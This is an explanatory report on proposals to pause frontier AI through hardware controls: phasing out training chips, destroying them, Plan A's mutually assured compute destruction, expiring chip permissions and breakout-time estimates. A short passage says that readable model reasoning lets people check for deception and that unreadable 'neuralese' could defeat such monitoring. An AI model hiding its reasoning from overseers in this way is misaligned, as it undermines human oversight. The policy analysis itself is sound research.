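The old chips would stay in use at first. Mint ties their retirement to the growth of inference-only production rather than to a fixed date. The stock figures given earlier imply that the industry is adding about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, for a total of about 50 million. If factories made only inference-only chips at that rate, they would need about 20 months to replace the whole stock, plus the time to design the new chips. The transition could be shorter if each new chip did more inference than an old one, or longer if factories struggled to switch.

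During the transition, the danger of seizure would be much the same as under monitored use. Fithian told Nautilus that states would need to register the vast majority of training-capable chips, and that sales and tax records would help because the chips are so expensive. These records are least useful for smuggled chips, because their buyers had good reason to avoid creating them. Retired chips would still work, so the parties would have to store them securely or destroy them.

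Once the old chips were gone, a state that seized chips would gain far less. It could run many copies of an existing model, which might help it search for better training methods. If the chips could load new weights, they might also help with the later stages of training, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and graders score them. The state would still need some chips capable of training to adjust the weights. Chips with a fixed model would be less useful for this, because they would always produce attempts with the old version.

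A state trying to break out of the pause might seize training-capable chips from the proposed scientific preserves, internationally governed sites where researchers could use such chips for declared, transparent work. A preserve would be an obvious target for its host government, so its size matters. In the earlier example of a model with ten times Astra's training work, a breakout time of at least two years would require all the preserves that one state could seize to hold fewer than about 950,000 H100-equivalents in total.

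Phase-out costs the owners less than immediate scrapping because many of the chips would have needed replacing within a few years anyway. The developers of approved models might profit, and the paper warns that regulation would have to stop them from exploiting their monopoly.

Checking a phase-out mostly means watching factories. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that Taiwan's TSMC dominates the advanced packaging of AI chips, that only three firms make the fast memory they need, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. *AI breakout time* adds that sales of $400 million machines are much easier to trace than sales worth $40,000. Inspectors would have to follow the chips from the start of production because, as Scher and colleagues say, it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip can do. They cite a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles that let inspectors monitor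 the gates of former missile plants for 13 years and x-ray some of the vehicles that left. Recognising a missile is easier than confirming that a chip cannot train a model, so inspectors would probably also need access to the chip designs.

Fithian and his co-authors think a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They assume both the United States and China take part. The table shows how many chips of the kind used for Astra would be needed to train a model with ten times Astra's training work in one year, ignoring preparation and losses. Without any gain in efficiency, it would take about 417,000 chips.

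| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 55,000 | 7,200 |
| 2-fold | 13,000 | 410 |
| 3-fold | 1,700 | 7 |

Scher and colleagues use the historical trend, in which efficiency triples each year. A cluster of seven such chips would be only slightly larger than the clusters they would leave unmonitored. Efficiency is unlikely to keep tripling for ten more years in a world that has stopped making training-capable chips, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. But even if it only doubled each year, a violator could manage with about 400 chips after a decade. The ten-year claim therefore depends on slow progress in training methods. Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research that leads to such progress, partly because ordinary consumer computers could otherwise eventually become dangerous.

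### Destruction

If the chips are destroyed, no state can seize them. Destruction is also easy to verify for declared chips, because inspectors can count them and watch the process. The MIRI draft forbids states from destroying chips without supervision and treats broken chips as working until someone has certified their destruction. Otherwise a government could report chips as scrapped and hide them.

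Destroying the chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents is worth about $1.6 trillion, though this is probably too high because newer chips offer more capacity for the money. Companies and consumers would also lose services they already rely on. States have scrapped expensive military equipment before when their rivals did the same. Scher and colleagues mention the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But warships are expensive to keep, while chips earn money, and a government might also want to keep its chips in case the agreement collapsed.

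Hidden chips are another reason to refuse. Smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, equal to about 5% of the number in the United States. If both countries scrapped only the chips they had declared, the smuggled ones could become the largest stock in the world, and nobody else would have the compute to catch up with a project that used them. Under ideal scaling, they could repeat Astra's training run in about two months, although in practice they are probably too scattered for that. American officials would therefore want to find nearly all of China's chips before scrapping their own, and Chinese officials would fear secret American stocks for the same reason.

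Scrapping chips also achieves little if the factories stay open. At the 2026 rate, the world's chipmakers produce 950,000 H100-equivalents in about 12 days, though installing them takes longer. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* therefore argues for dismantling the factories as well as the chips. It stresses that TSMC's knowledge is spread across the whole company. This means a state could not replace a closed factory just by hiring a few engineers. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the supply chain were also gone. They still prefer monitored use, because they think inspectors can track chips and do not think the longer breakout time is clearly worth losing all AI services.

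Even then, some states would rebuild faster than others. Today the United States would probably have the advantage, since it designs most of the chips and its allies make the key machines. Fithian says that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs parts from abroad. The US advantage could change over a long pause. Forethought fears that under Plan A, China would catch up in chip technology and then benefit from its larger industrial base. The United States would therefore do better if the chips were destroyed early, and China if they were destroyed late, which is another obstacle to agreeing on a date.

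### Whether to hold back hardware or software

All of these arrangements become harder as the number of chips grows, yet Plan A would let that number grow for years while holding back software. Plan A seeks the economic benefits of AI as well as safety. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor.

The safety argument for extra chips is that they allow large models that reason in readable text, which people can check for signs of deception or dangerous plans. If the number of chips is fixed, further progress has to come from new methods, and some of the most effective may rely on unreadable internal codes, which researchers call "neuralese".

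Forethought, which leans towards freezing hardware first, thinks developers will eventually have to learn to make neuralese systems safe, because otherwise a ban on them would have to last forever and anyone who broke it would gain an immediate lead. Under Plan A, developers would first use the extra chips to build a very capable AI with readable reasoning, which would then help them develop neuralese safely. With a hardware freeze, they would have to start on neuralese with a weaker assistant. However, the extra chips would also allow a much faster burst of AI progress if the agreement failed.

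How good a bargain this is depends on what would happen without an agreement. If AI were 99% likely to cause human extinction anyway, Forethought says, a faster burst could hardly increase the risk. If the risk were 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented the burst, the additional chips could greatly increase the danger.

Plan A would also increase the number of countries and companies that could cause such a burst. According to Forethought, the American share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20% and that of all other countries from 12% to 45%. A more even distribution might make China more willing to sign, but it would also require more governments to trust one another not to break out.

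Secret projects could benefit from leaked software during a hardware freeze. To prevent this, Forethought suggests better security and a preference for methods that work only with very large numbers of chips. Developers could also tailor their software to the hardware of approved projects, so that it runs badly on other hardware. Plan A could also help secret projects, because a growing stock of chips gives smugglers more to divert. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for controlling production because data centres are easier to hide than chip factories. This is true of small data centres, but the largest have power lines and cooling equipment that are visible from space.

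Scher and colleagues would ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips, with optional caps on chip production. This leaves the smallest overhang but gives up most of the help that more capable AI could provide with safety research.

Inference-only chips might offer a compromise that neither Plan A nor Forethought's alternative includes. If these were the only chips allowed to increase in number, people could run large readable models more widely without adding to the hardware available for training. Developers would still need training-capable chips to create those models, perhaps in a preserve. In a breakout, a violator could use the new chips to run thousands of AI researchers, unless each chip could run only an approved model that was too weak to do AI research.

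## The proposal that each side be able to destroy the other's chips

Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), the safeguard in Plan A, would let the United States and China each destroy most of the other's chips. It resembles an earlier idea that needs no agreement.

### From threats of sabotage to an agreed weakness

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that the great powers can deter one another from bidding for dominance through AI. If one state tried, its rivals would feel threatened enough to sabotage the project by hacking its training runs or, at worst, attacking its data centres. A state that expected this would hold back. The three called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and thought it could be stable if states took care to maintain it. They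 advised states to set out in advance how a dispute would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them.

MAIM doesn't require anyone to sign an agreement, which makes it easier to start than a treaty but also less certain to work. A government that expects sabotage has good reason to guard its data centres and keep its training runs secret, so its rivals cannot be sure that an attack would succeed. An attack would also strike the government's territory and might start a war. If the government doubts that its rivals would take that risk, it has little reason to slow down.

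*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* calls MACD a version of MAIM, since the threat is still to the rival's hardware. Under MACD, though, both governments create the weak points deliberately. Each gives the other a way to switch off its new chips and, as a fallback, builds its new data centres where the other can reach them. An attack is then much more likely to work and need not hit anyone's homeland. In return, both governments give up defences that a state under MAIM would keep. The AI Futures Project also describes a separate course, Plan B, in which the United States, without an agreement, sabotages other countries' projects to buy time, but does not recommend it.

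### Which chips would be exposed

In the scenario, published in July 2026, governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030, according to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement.

In the first steps of the plan described in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project thinks the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors in the chip factories would check that all new chips also went to inspected sites.

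MACD would supplement these inspections. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from late July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo says the purpose of MACD is to make progress reversible. If the agreement collapses, both countries should be roughly where they were before it, so each would destroy the data centres that the other had built since the signing. In Forethought's account, nearly all data centres would be exposed to destruction, including those built before the signing. The two accounts are consistent once the stock of chips has grown, because at the scenario's fivefold yearly growth, chips made since the signing would be 80% of the stock after one year, 96% after two and more than 99% after three.

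On Kokotajlo's account, MACD would do little to stop a state from seizing the chips it already had when it signed. In the first months there would be almost nothing new to destroy, and a state that broke the agreement could resume training with its old stock. The other side would have to rely on inspections and ordinary diplomatic pressure. MACD is meant instead to prevent a violation in 2033 with 100 times as much compute as in 2030. A violator might still reach superintelligence, but only at roughly the earlier pace, apart from any gains from better software.

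The reserves that Plan A keeps in cold storage would not be exposed. According to Forethought, they match what each country had before the deal.

### Codes, foreign sites and exposed factories

New American chips would need regular coded "continue" messages from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this would be a bloodless way to enforce the agreement, but that one government might suspect the other of having found a way around the codes.

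A cruder safeguard is for each country to build its data centres abroad, near the other's territory. If the agreement broke down, China could seize the American sites in a neighbouring country such as Mongolia, and the United States could seize the Chinese ones in a country such as Canada. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy their own chips first to keep them from the other side. He prefers this arrangement to keeping the data centres at home, where China might have to fire missiles at Northern Virginia, right outside Washington, to destroy the American ones.

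A great deal then depends on the staff, because the chips in Mongolia would need messages from China to work. If Chinese troops captured them intact, China could send the messages itself and use the chips, so an arrangement meant to make seizure pointless would have made it easier. If both countries captured the other's chips intact, they would in effect swap stocks, and China would gain because the United States has more chips in the scenario. Designers could reduce this danger by making each chip also require a code from its owner, or by letting the owner destroy it remotely.

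The host countries also have to agree. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if Canada was chosen as an easy target for the United States. The article replies that this is not especially hard as long as the economics work. Kokotajlo would look for another country if Canada refused. He thinks Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might welcome the investment, a share in some of the data centres and the right to see what they were doing. The hosts would also gain some physical power over the chips, so the agreement would depend on at least four governments instead of two.

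If more countries had advanced AI, it would be even harder to decide where to put the data centres. Forethought asks where Europe's would go if Europe caught up. If some were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States could not destroy all of them itself. It would have to trust China to act against a European violation, and it could not stop China and Europe if they broke the agreement together.

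Chip factories would be vulnerable too, because Plan A puts them in special economic zones that the rival could easily destroy. The same zones would hold the robots that, by the 2030s in the scenario, can quickly build new factories. *Introducing Plan A* also justifies the zones as a way to keep economic growth under joint control. If two equal economies grew at 150% and 100% a year, the faster one would be nine times as large as the other after ten years. Forethought concludes that carrying out MACD in full would destroy the vast majority of the physical economy, because so much industry would be in the zones.

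Ordinary people would lose their incomes as well. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work. The government pays everyone a citizens' dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and rises and falls with the country's compute. An American president who ordered an attack on China's chips would therefore expect China to destroy American chips in return, which would eliminate most of American voters' income.

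### What would count as a breach

Plan A does not list violations that would justify destroying chips. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours several examples of how the agreement could break down. A country might start an intelligence explosion and ignore all threats and pleas to stop. It might shut the others out of its data centres, so that nobody could tell what it was doing. A war, for example over Taiwan, might also end cooperation even though nobody had broken the rules on AI. In each case, one side could no longer be sure that the other wasn't racing ahead on the new chips.

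Governments would settle smaller disputes through diplomacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, discusses an example from the scenario in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while people use it. This would be very profitable, but developers by then judge a model's safety by testing it before release, and a model that kept learning could change after the test. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American ones want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other and bargain, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In the scenario, countries generally ban whatever a majority of them considers unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

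The critic objects that this hardly counts as an agreement, because agreements normally limit what the parties can settle by force. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure meant to produce different results from a contest of power. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", since Plan A would let two rivals cripple each other's economies without telling them how to resolve a disagreement before it came to that.

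One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better scheme if someone proposed one. He thinks transparency and MACD would improve on the present situation even without a better scheme. The critic doubts that the gap is easy to fill, because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

A variant called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy adds an international body that could in principle decide whether a country had broken the rules. This would make it harder for a government to invent a breach. But choosing the body's members would raise the same difficulty, since neither the United States nor China is likely to give other countries the deciding vote on whether it loses its data centres.

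Kokotajlo wants the threat of destruction to be credible only in extreme cases. He thinks no government should be able to race to superintelligence unopposed or to veto every project it dislikes. He doubts that the United States could credibly threaten to destroy China's compute over work on continual learning. It would instead have to use tariffs, export controls or, he suggests, withholding an invitation to the Olympics. Because destruction would harm both sides so much, governments should use it only to prevent something they feared even more.

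### Why a violator is supposed to lose

Suppose that in 2033 the American government takes control of its data centres in Mongolia and starts an intelligence explosion. China notices, stops sending the messages and moves in to destroy the chips. The United States loses its new hardware before the training produces anything decisive, and probably destroys China's new chips in return. If American leaders expected this, they would have no reason to seize the chips.

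For the threat to work, China has to detect the violation, decide how to respond and destroy the chips before the United States has results it can keep without them. The time available shrinks as the stock of chips grows. Kokotajlo gives the example of a project that is one year from superintelligence in 2029 and perhaps one month away in 2033. If China needed a week (three days to notice a violation, two to decide and two to destroy the chips), it would act in time against the two-week burst that Forethought's figures imply for 2033, but not against the burst of less than a day that they imply for 2040. Even in 2033, China might be too late if the United States had already copied its most important results to other sites.

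To make detection fast, Plan A would require companies to publish what they do in their research data centres, though work for customers would stay private. Kokotajlo describes a website that shows the logs in real time, so that rival companies and governments could raise the alarm at once. He prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could race ahead between visits. An auditor might also mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research, whereas a competitor would have the knowledge and the incentive to expose it.

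The other government must also be willing to lose its own new chips, and Forethought is more worried about this than about detection or the speed of destruction. Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge, but thinks they need to be huge for governments to treat destruction as a last resort.

Finally, the violator must not have enough hidden chips to win without the exposed ones. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the missing 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo adds in his interview with 80,000 Hours that anyone who thinks a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the largest data centres to do it within months. This is a good argument for having an agreement, but it does not make the hidden cluster less dangerous. Kokotajlo also worries that smuggled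 chips could leave China unable to prove that it had no secret reserve, even if it wanted to.

### What destruction would leave

Forethought gives the shares of compute that countries would have in 2040, before and after destruction. The table converts these shares into amounts by setting the world's total compute before the deal at 100 units. The conversion assumes that the total grows 10,000-fold by 2040, as in Forethought's reading of the scenario, and that only the cold storage survives.

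| | Share in 2040 | Share of cold storage | Units in 2040 | Units left after destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% | 350,000 | 80 |
| China | 20% | 8% | 200,000 | 8 |
| All other countries | 45% | 12% | 450,000 | 12 |

The United States would keep about 1/4,400 of its compute and China 1/25,000. The United States would go from having 1.75 times as much compute as China to having ten times as much.

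This affects how believable each side's threat is. If China broke the agreement, the United States could destroy the chips and end up much further ahead of China than before, though the losses would be enormous. If the United States broke it, China could punish it only by accepting a tenfold disadvantage. China's threat is therefore less believable, even though it has to restrain the country with more compute.

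However, China might still prefer destruction to doing nothing if it believed that the United States was about to reach superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. A 20% share of compute would do little to protect China from that, and destruction would at least delay it. The ten-to-one ratio would also hold only at first, and China's industrial strength might let it catch up as both countries rebuilt.

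The two countries' interests in the agreement would also diverge over time. China's share of the world's compute would grow, but if the agreement collapsed and the chips were destroyed, China would lose that gain and the United States would recover the share it had given up. An American government that cared mainly about its lead over China would therefore gain more from a collapse in 2040 than in 2031. If both countries instead held cold storage in the ratio of 35 to 20, destruction would not change the balance between them, and China's threat would be more credible. But the United States would then have to give up most of its present lead permanently.

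If the United States and China destroyed only each other's exposed chips, the rest of the world would have more than 99.9% of all remaining compute. Neither country would likely accept this, so the threat has to extend to other countries' chips, even if those countries had nothing to do with the violation. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, says that MACD would allow any one of two to five actors to start a "global compute winter". He still considers this a big improvement on plans that would let a few actors cut off their opponents while exempting themselves.

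Destruction would also have to be almost complete to return the countries to where they started. If 1% of the exposed American chips survived in 2040, that would be 3,500 units, about 44 times the American reserve. China could match the American reserve by secretly diverting just 0.04% of its own 2040 stock, or about 0.16% if the world's compute grew at the slowest rate that Plan A considers. An inspection system that missed 1.5% of the chips might be good enough in 2030, but it would miss far too many of the chips made afterwards. The auditors in the factories therefore matter a great deal. It is easier to follow a chip from the day it is made than to track down one sold years ago, but the auditors would have to keep track of almost every new chip.

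These numbers depend on the 10,000-fold increase, which is close to the current trend. Ten more years at the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured would multiply the stock about 14,000-fold. But a lack of money or electricity could easily slow growth before then. With a smaller stock, the parties could tolerate more leaks and would have less to lose by carrying out the threat.

### How likely the authors think it is

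The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A and, according to 80,000 Hours, puts the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20%. Kokotajlo estimates that even if governments followed the plan, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. These figures imply a 4–17% chance that something like Plan A happens and avoids catastrophe. The estimates are rough, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project says that a complete shutdown of AI development, which the scenario calls Plan S, might be better than Plan A.

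MACD may be one of the harder parts to accept. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain, while the danger from signing is concrete, because a government would put its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. Kokotajlo thinks the United States would probably be more reluctant to sign than China, because a country in the lead is more likely to believe it can safely keep going. He now thinks Plan A might have been better if it had begun with domestic American regulation, such as a rule that AI companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers. Under that version, the United States would approach China about a joint agreement only if China then raced ahead.

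## Ways to disable chips, and how long the effect lasts

If the United States broke the agreement in its Mongolian data centres, American staff could lock the inspectors out before China reacted. China would then need to disable the chips without the staff's help, and several methods of doing so fail once the violator controls the building. The methods also disable chips for different lengths of time, from a few minutes to several years.

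### Five ways to stop a chip

Cutting the power is the simplest way to disable chips. An operator can switch off a data centre in minutes and switch it back on later with the chips undamaged. *How to Catch a GPU* treats complete shutdown as a last resort that remains reliable when other checks leave doubts. Shutdown is reliable as long as the operator obeys the inspectors, but a state that has seized the site can restore the power unless the electricity comes from another country's grid. A government that seizes chips at home normally controls the grid too.

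Staff can also remove network cables and switches, so that the chips can still serve customers but cannot train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside, which they think would take only minor changes to existing technology. By the MIRI draft's figures, one such group of H100s would need about three months to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and roughly 750 years to do as much work as GPT-6 Astra's training run. A state that wanted to repeat that run would therefore have to reconnect thousands of groups. This would take longer if the other parties had moved the cables and switches abroad, but the state could still buy or make new ones.

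A chip with a built-in shutdown function could be stopped remotely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests hardware that would let authorities switch off large clusters remotely, or that would switch off a cluster automatically if it exceeded a set size. A remote command can take effect in seconds, but only if the site is still connected to the outside world. Scher and Thiergart also describe an enclosure that would destroy a chip when it detected tampering, without an outside command.

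With an expiring permission, such as Plan A's continue messages, the chip stops by itself unless someone renews the permission.

Physical destruction still works after a state has overcome all other controls. But the owner's staff are unlikely to destroy the chips for a rival, so the rival may have to send troops or missiles. Plan A would put data centres abroad partly to make such an attack less dangerous.

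The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | Speed | Reversible? | Who can do it | After a state seizes the site | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | Minutes | Yes, almost at once | Operator, grid company, host state | Works only if the power comes from outside the state's reach | Yes |
| Removing links or parts | Days to weeks | Yes, in weeks or months | Operator's staff, under inspection | Works until the state replaces the parts | Yes |
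| Expiring permission | Up to one permission period | Yes, by renewal | Whoever issues the permissions | Works, at least for a time | No |
| Shutdown command | Seconds | Depends on the design | Whoever holds the codes | Works only if the command gets through | No |
| Physical destruction | Hours to days | No | Staff, host state, rival's armed forces | Works, but may require an attack | Yes |

The last column mostly follows the grades in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). Controls at the level of the data centre, including kill switches and limits on the links between chips, get a high grade, meaning there are no technological hurdles. Mechanisms built into the chips get a low grade, meaning there are not even working prototypes. So apart from destruction, the methods that are ready depend largely on who controls the building,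 and the ones that could keep working after a seizure still need development.

Others expect that development to be quick. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* suggests that "within a year" new firmware, the basic software stored on a chip, could require users to obtain licences. PauseAI campaigns for a pause and has an interest in making one look practical, but Scher and Thiergart also thought engineers could probably develop and test a secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. However, they expected the vast majority of the verification methods they studied to need years of research.

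### Permissions that expire

A chip with an expiring permission stops running after a limited time unless it first receives a message with a valid digital signature, a code that only the issuer can produce but that the chip can check. The issuer could therefore disable the chips without reaching them, by no longer sending messages. A state that seized such chips would have to persuade the issuer to renew the permissions, even if it had the buildings, engineers and electricity to run them.

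The main advantage of an expiring permission over a shutdown command is that it stops the chips even if a violator cuts the connection, which would keep a command from arriving. The drawback is that an accidental connection fault also stops the chips.

How long each permission should last depends on how these two dangers compare. Suppose a state seizes 500,000 chips like those used for Astra, has secretly finished its preparations and reaches 60% efficiency. It would need 50 days to repeat Astra's training run. Suppose also that the issuer takes three days to notice the seizure and two more to decide on a response, and renews the permissions until then. If it renews them often, each chip has almost a full permission period left when the renewals stop.

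| Length of each permission | Time the state can train | Share of an Astra-sized run | Time lost in a three-day outage of the messaging system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 days | 10% | 71 hours |
| 1 day | 6 days | 12% | 48 hours |
| 1 week | 12 days | 24% | None |
| 30 days | 35 days | 70% | None |
| 90 days | 95 days | 190% | None |

Shortening the period from 30 days to a week would deny the state almost half of a training run, and the chips would still work through a three-day outage. A period of one day would deny it another eighth of a run, but the same outage would stop the chips for two days. Going from a day to an hour would gain very little, because the issuer's delay would give the state most of its training time.

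An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. Assuming a working life of five years, each day that an H100-equivalent sits idle wastes about $17. A two-day outage of the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States at the end of 2025 would waste about $480 million, and the companies that rely on those chips might lose much more.

A week therefore looks like a sensible length in this example. It would work less well if the stock of chips grew as Plan A predicts, because 12 days of training would cover most of the two-week burst that Forethought's figures imply for 2033. Even hourly permissions would be too slow for the 14-hour burst of 2040 unless the issuer noticed the seizure and acted within a few hours.

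Designers could make an outage less disruptive by having the chips lose only some functions at first. The processor that Scher and Thiergart describe could control which other chips a chip communicates with. When a permission expired, the processor could cut the links needed for large-scale training but let small groups of chips continue to serve customers. The chips would stop completely only if the messages did not resume within, say, a month. Customers would hardly notice a short outage, but a state that had seized the chips would have to give up large training runs immediately. It could still run existing models for that month, which might help its researchers.

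Licences could also limit the amount of computation instead of the time. PauseAI describes firmware that would require a new licence after the chip has run for a set number of operating cycles. A chip in storage would not use up its licence, so the owner would not need to keep renewing it. But the owner could save up unused licences, and a state that seized the chips would get those as well.

A state that holds the chips may eventually defeat any controls built into them. The other parties would therefore have to use the time before then to negotiate or prepare a more lasting response.

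### Precedents from Taiwan

The best-known example of a remote shutdown capability in the chip industry involves the machines that make chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in a story also carried by The Japan Times (2024), that the Dutch company ASML and its Taiwanese customer TSMC could disable TSMC's most advanced lithography machines if China invaded Taiwan. These machines print the smallest circuits on chips and cost more than €200 million each. According to the Bangkok Post's version of the story, ASML could shut the machines off remotely and had assured Dutch officials of this.

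The report relies on anonymous sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, had given it some indirect support when he told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable, but he did not mention a remote switch. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024), Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, writes that the Dutch government has practised using the switch, but Bloomberg reported only that it had run simulations of an invasion. It is therefore plausible that the machines can be disabled remotely, but there is no public proof.

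McKinney also points out that, before invading, China might cut the fifteen fibre-optic cables that connect Taiwan to the internet, and the shut-off command might then never reach the machines. He considers Taiwan's satellite links an inadequate substitute.

Even without a command, the machines would soon stop working if ASML stopped supplying spare parts, according to Bloomberg's sources. An invader would therefore need ASML's continued help, much as a state that seized chips with expiring permissions would need the issuer to renew them. Finished AI chips, by contrast, keep working without regular help from their supplier, so Plan A would have to create that dependence deliberately.

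*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published in the US Army War College's journal, makes the more drastic proposal that Taiwan should threaten to destroy the factories themselves. McKinney and Harris argued that the United States could no longer be sure of preventing a Chinese conquest, so Taiwan should make conquest economically painful. Losing TSMC's factories would cripple China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war. To make the threat believable, they suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed. The United States would also offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers. As a precedent, they cited Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron mines to deter a German attack in the Second World War.

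Taiwan has not adopted the proposal. In October 2022 the head of its National Security Bureau, Chen Ming-tong, denied any plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants, Taiwan News reported. He considered destruction unnecessary. Tom's Hardware explains that China could not keep the factories running without foreign equipment and very pure materials. In 2023 an American congressman suggested warning China that the United States would blow up TSMC. Taiwan's defence minister then said that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of Taiwanese facilities, according to Digital Watch's *Taiwan’s Defense Minister pledges to provide defence to TSMC from US threats*.

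Elbridge Colby, whom Trump nominated to run policy at the Pentagon, favoured destroying Taiwan's chip factories if China invaded and did not want to leave the decision to Taiwan, Tom's Hardware reported. A commentator at the Council on Foreign Relations objected that China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips, and would invade only if it had already accepted the economic losses. McKinney replies that the factories can still affect China's decision to invade, because they add to what it could gain. He also doubts that foreign suppliers are a sufficient safeguard, because Chinese engineers have already achieved more than observers expected with older lithography machines.

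These precedents are most relevant to chips that a host country or an invader captures. In Taiwan, the machines' owner and supplier both want to deny them to an invader. A government that breaks a pause by seizing chips on its own territory would probably have the owner's staff on its side, so the agreement itself would have to give a rival a way to disable the chips. Taiwan's reluctance also suggests that a government may refuse to endanger its most valuable industry, even when the threat is meant to protect that industry. Under MACD, the United States and China would have to make a similar commitment.

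### How long it takes to replace the chips

Chips that have stopped for lack of a message can resume work as soon as the messages return. Destroyed chips need replacing. If the factories survive, the recovery time is roughly

destroyed stock ÷ yearly output.

Replacing all the world's AI chips would take 20 months, the same as for a phase-out, because there are about 50 million H100-equivalents to replace and production is 30 million a year.

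The time needed to replace the stock depends more on how fast it has been growing than on its exact size. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gave a total of more than 15 million in January 2026, while Epoch AI's later estimate of chips sold by the end of 2025 is about 20 million. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. If so, two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of 2025, and replacing all of it at that year's rate would have taken 18 months with either total.

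Recovery would be faster if output continued to grow. Epoch AI estimates that companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024. With steady growth, factories would replace a destroyed stock in the time an undamaged stock would have taken to double. That is about nine months at the measured growth of 2.6-fold a year, or about ten months at the 2.25-fold growth that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects.

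| What happens to production | Time to replace 50 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| The stock would have grown 2.6-fold a year | 9 months |
| The stock would have grown 2.25-fold a year | 10 months |
| Output stays at 30 million a year | 20 months |
| Half of the output is lost | 3.3 years |
| Nine-tenths of the output is lost | 17 years |

The last two rows assume that nobody rebuilds the lost factories, so they are upper limits. They still show why Plan A exposes both factories and data centres to destruction. The shorter times may be underestimates, because an attack could also ruin buildings, power lines and cooling systems, and investors might hesitate to pay for new ones.

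If the stock of chips is growing rapidly, losing every existing chip has little effect in the longer term. At 2.6-fold annual growth, an undamaged stock would be ten times as large after about two years and five months, and nine-tenths of it would be newer chips. If an attack destroyed all of today's chips but left the factories alone, the stock would reach that size only about five weeks later than it would have otherwise.

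### A model of attacks on compute

Destroying chips matters only to the extent that it delays more capable AI. In one quantitative model of a race to superintelligence, attacks on American or Chinese compute alone would cause a delay of roughly one to five years.

The model first sets the "effective compute" needed to train the AI that the attacker wants to prevent. Effective compute combines the quantity of hardware with the efficiency of the software. The model then projects each country's hardware, using AI 2027's forecast for global growth and Epoch AI's data on how it is distributed. It assumes that China's share will have fallen to 9% by the time of the attack. Another component, based on the AI Futures Project's work, estimates how quickly software improves with a given amount of compute. The author then removes some of a country's hardware, runs the projection again and compares the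 dates at which the country reaches the target with and without the loss.

Attacks that destroy 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute, but leave the factories alone, have very little effect because new chips arrive too quickly. Attacks on the main chip and packaging factories cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if they happen early, before the defender has most of the chips it needs. Attacking both the data centres and the factories doesn't make the peak delay much longer, but the attack remains effective until a later date.

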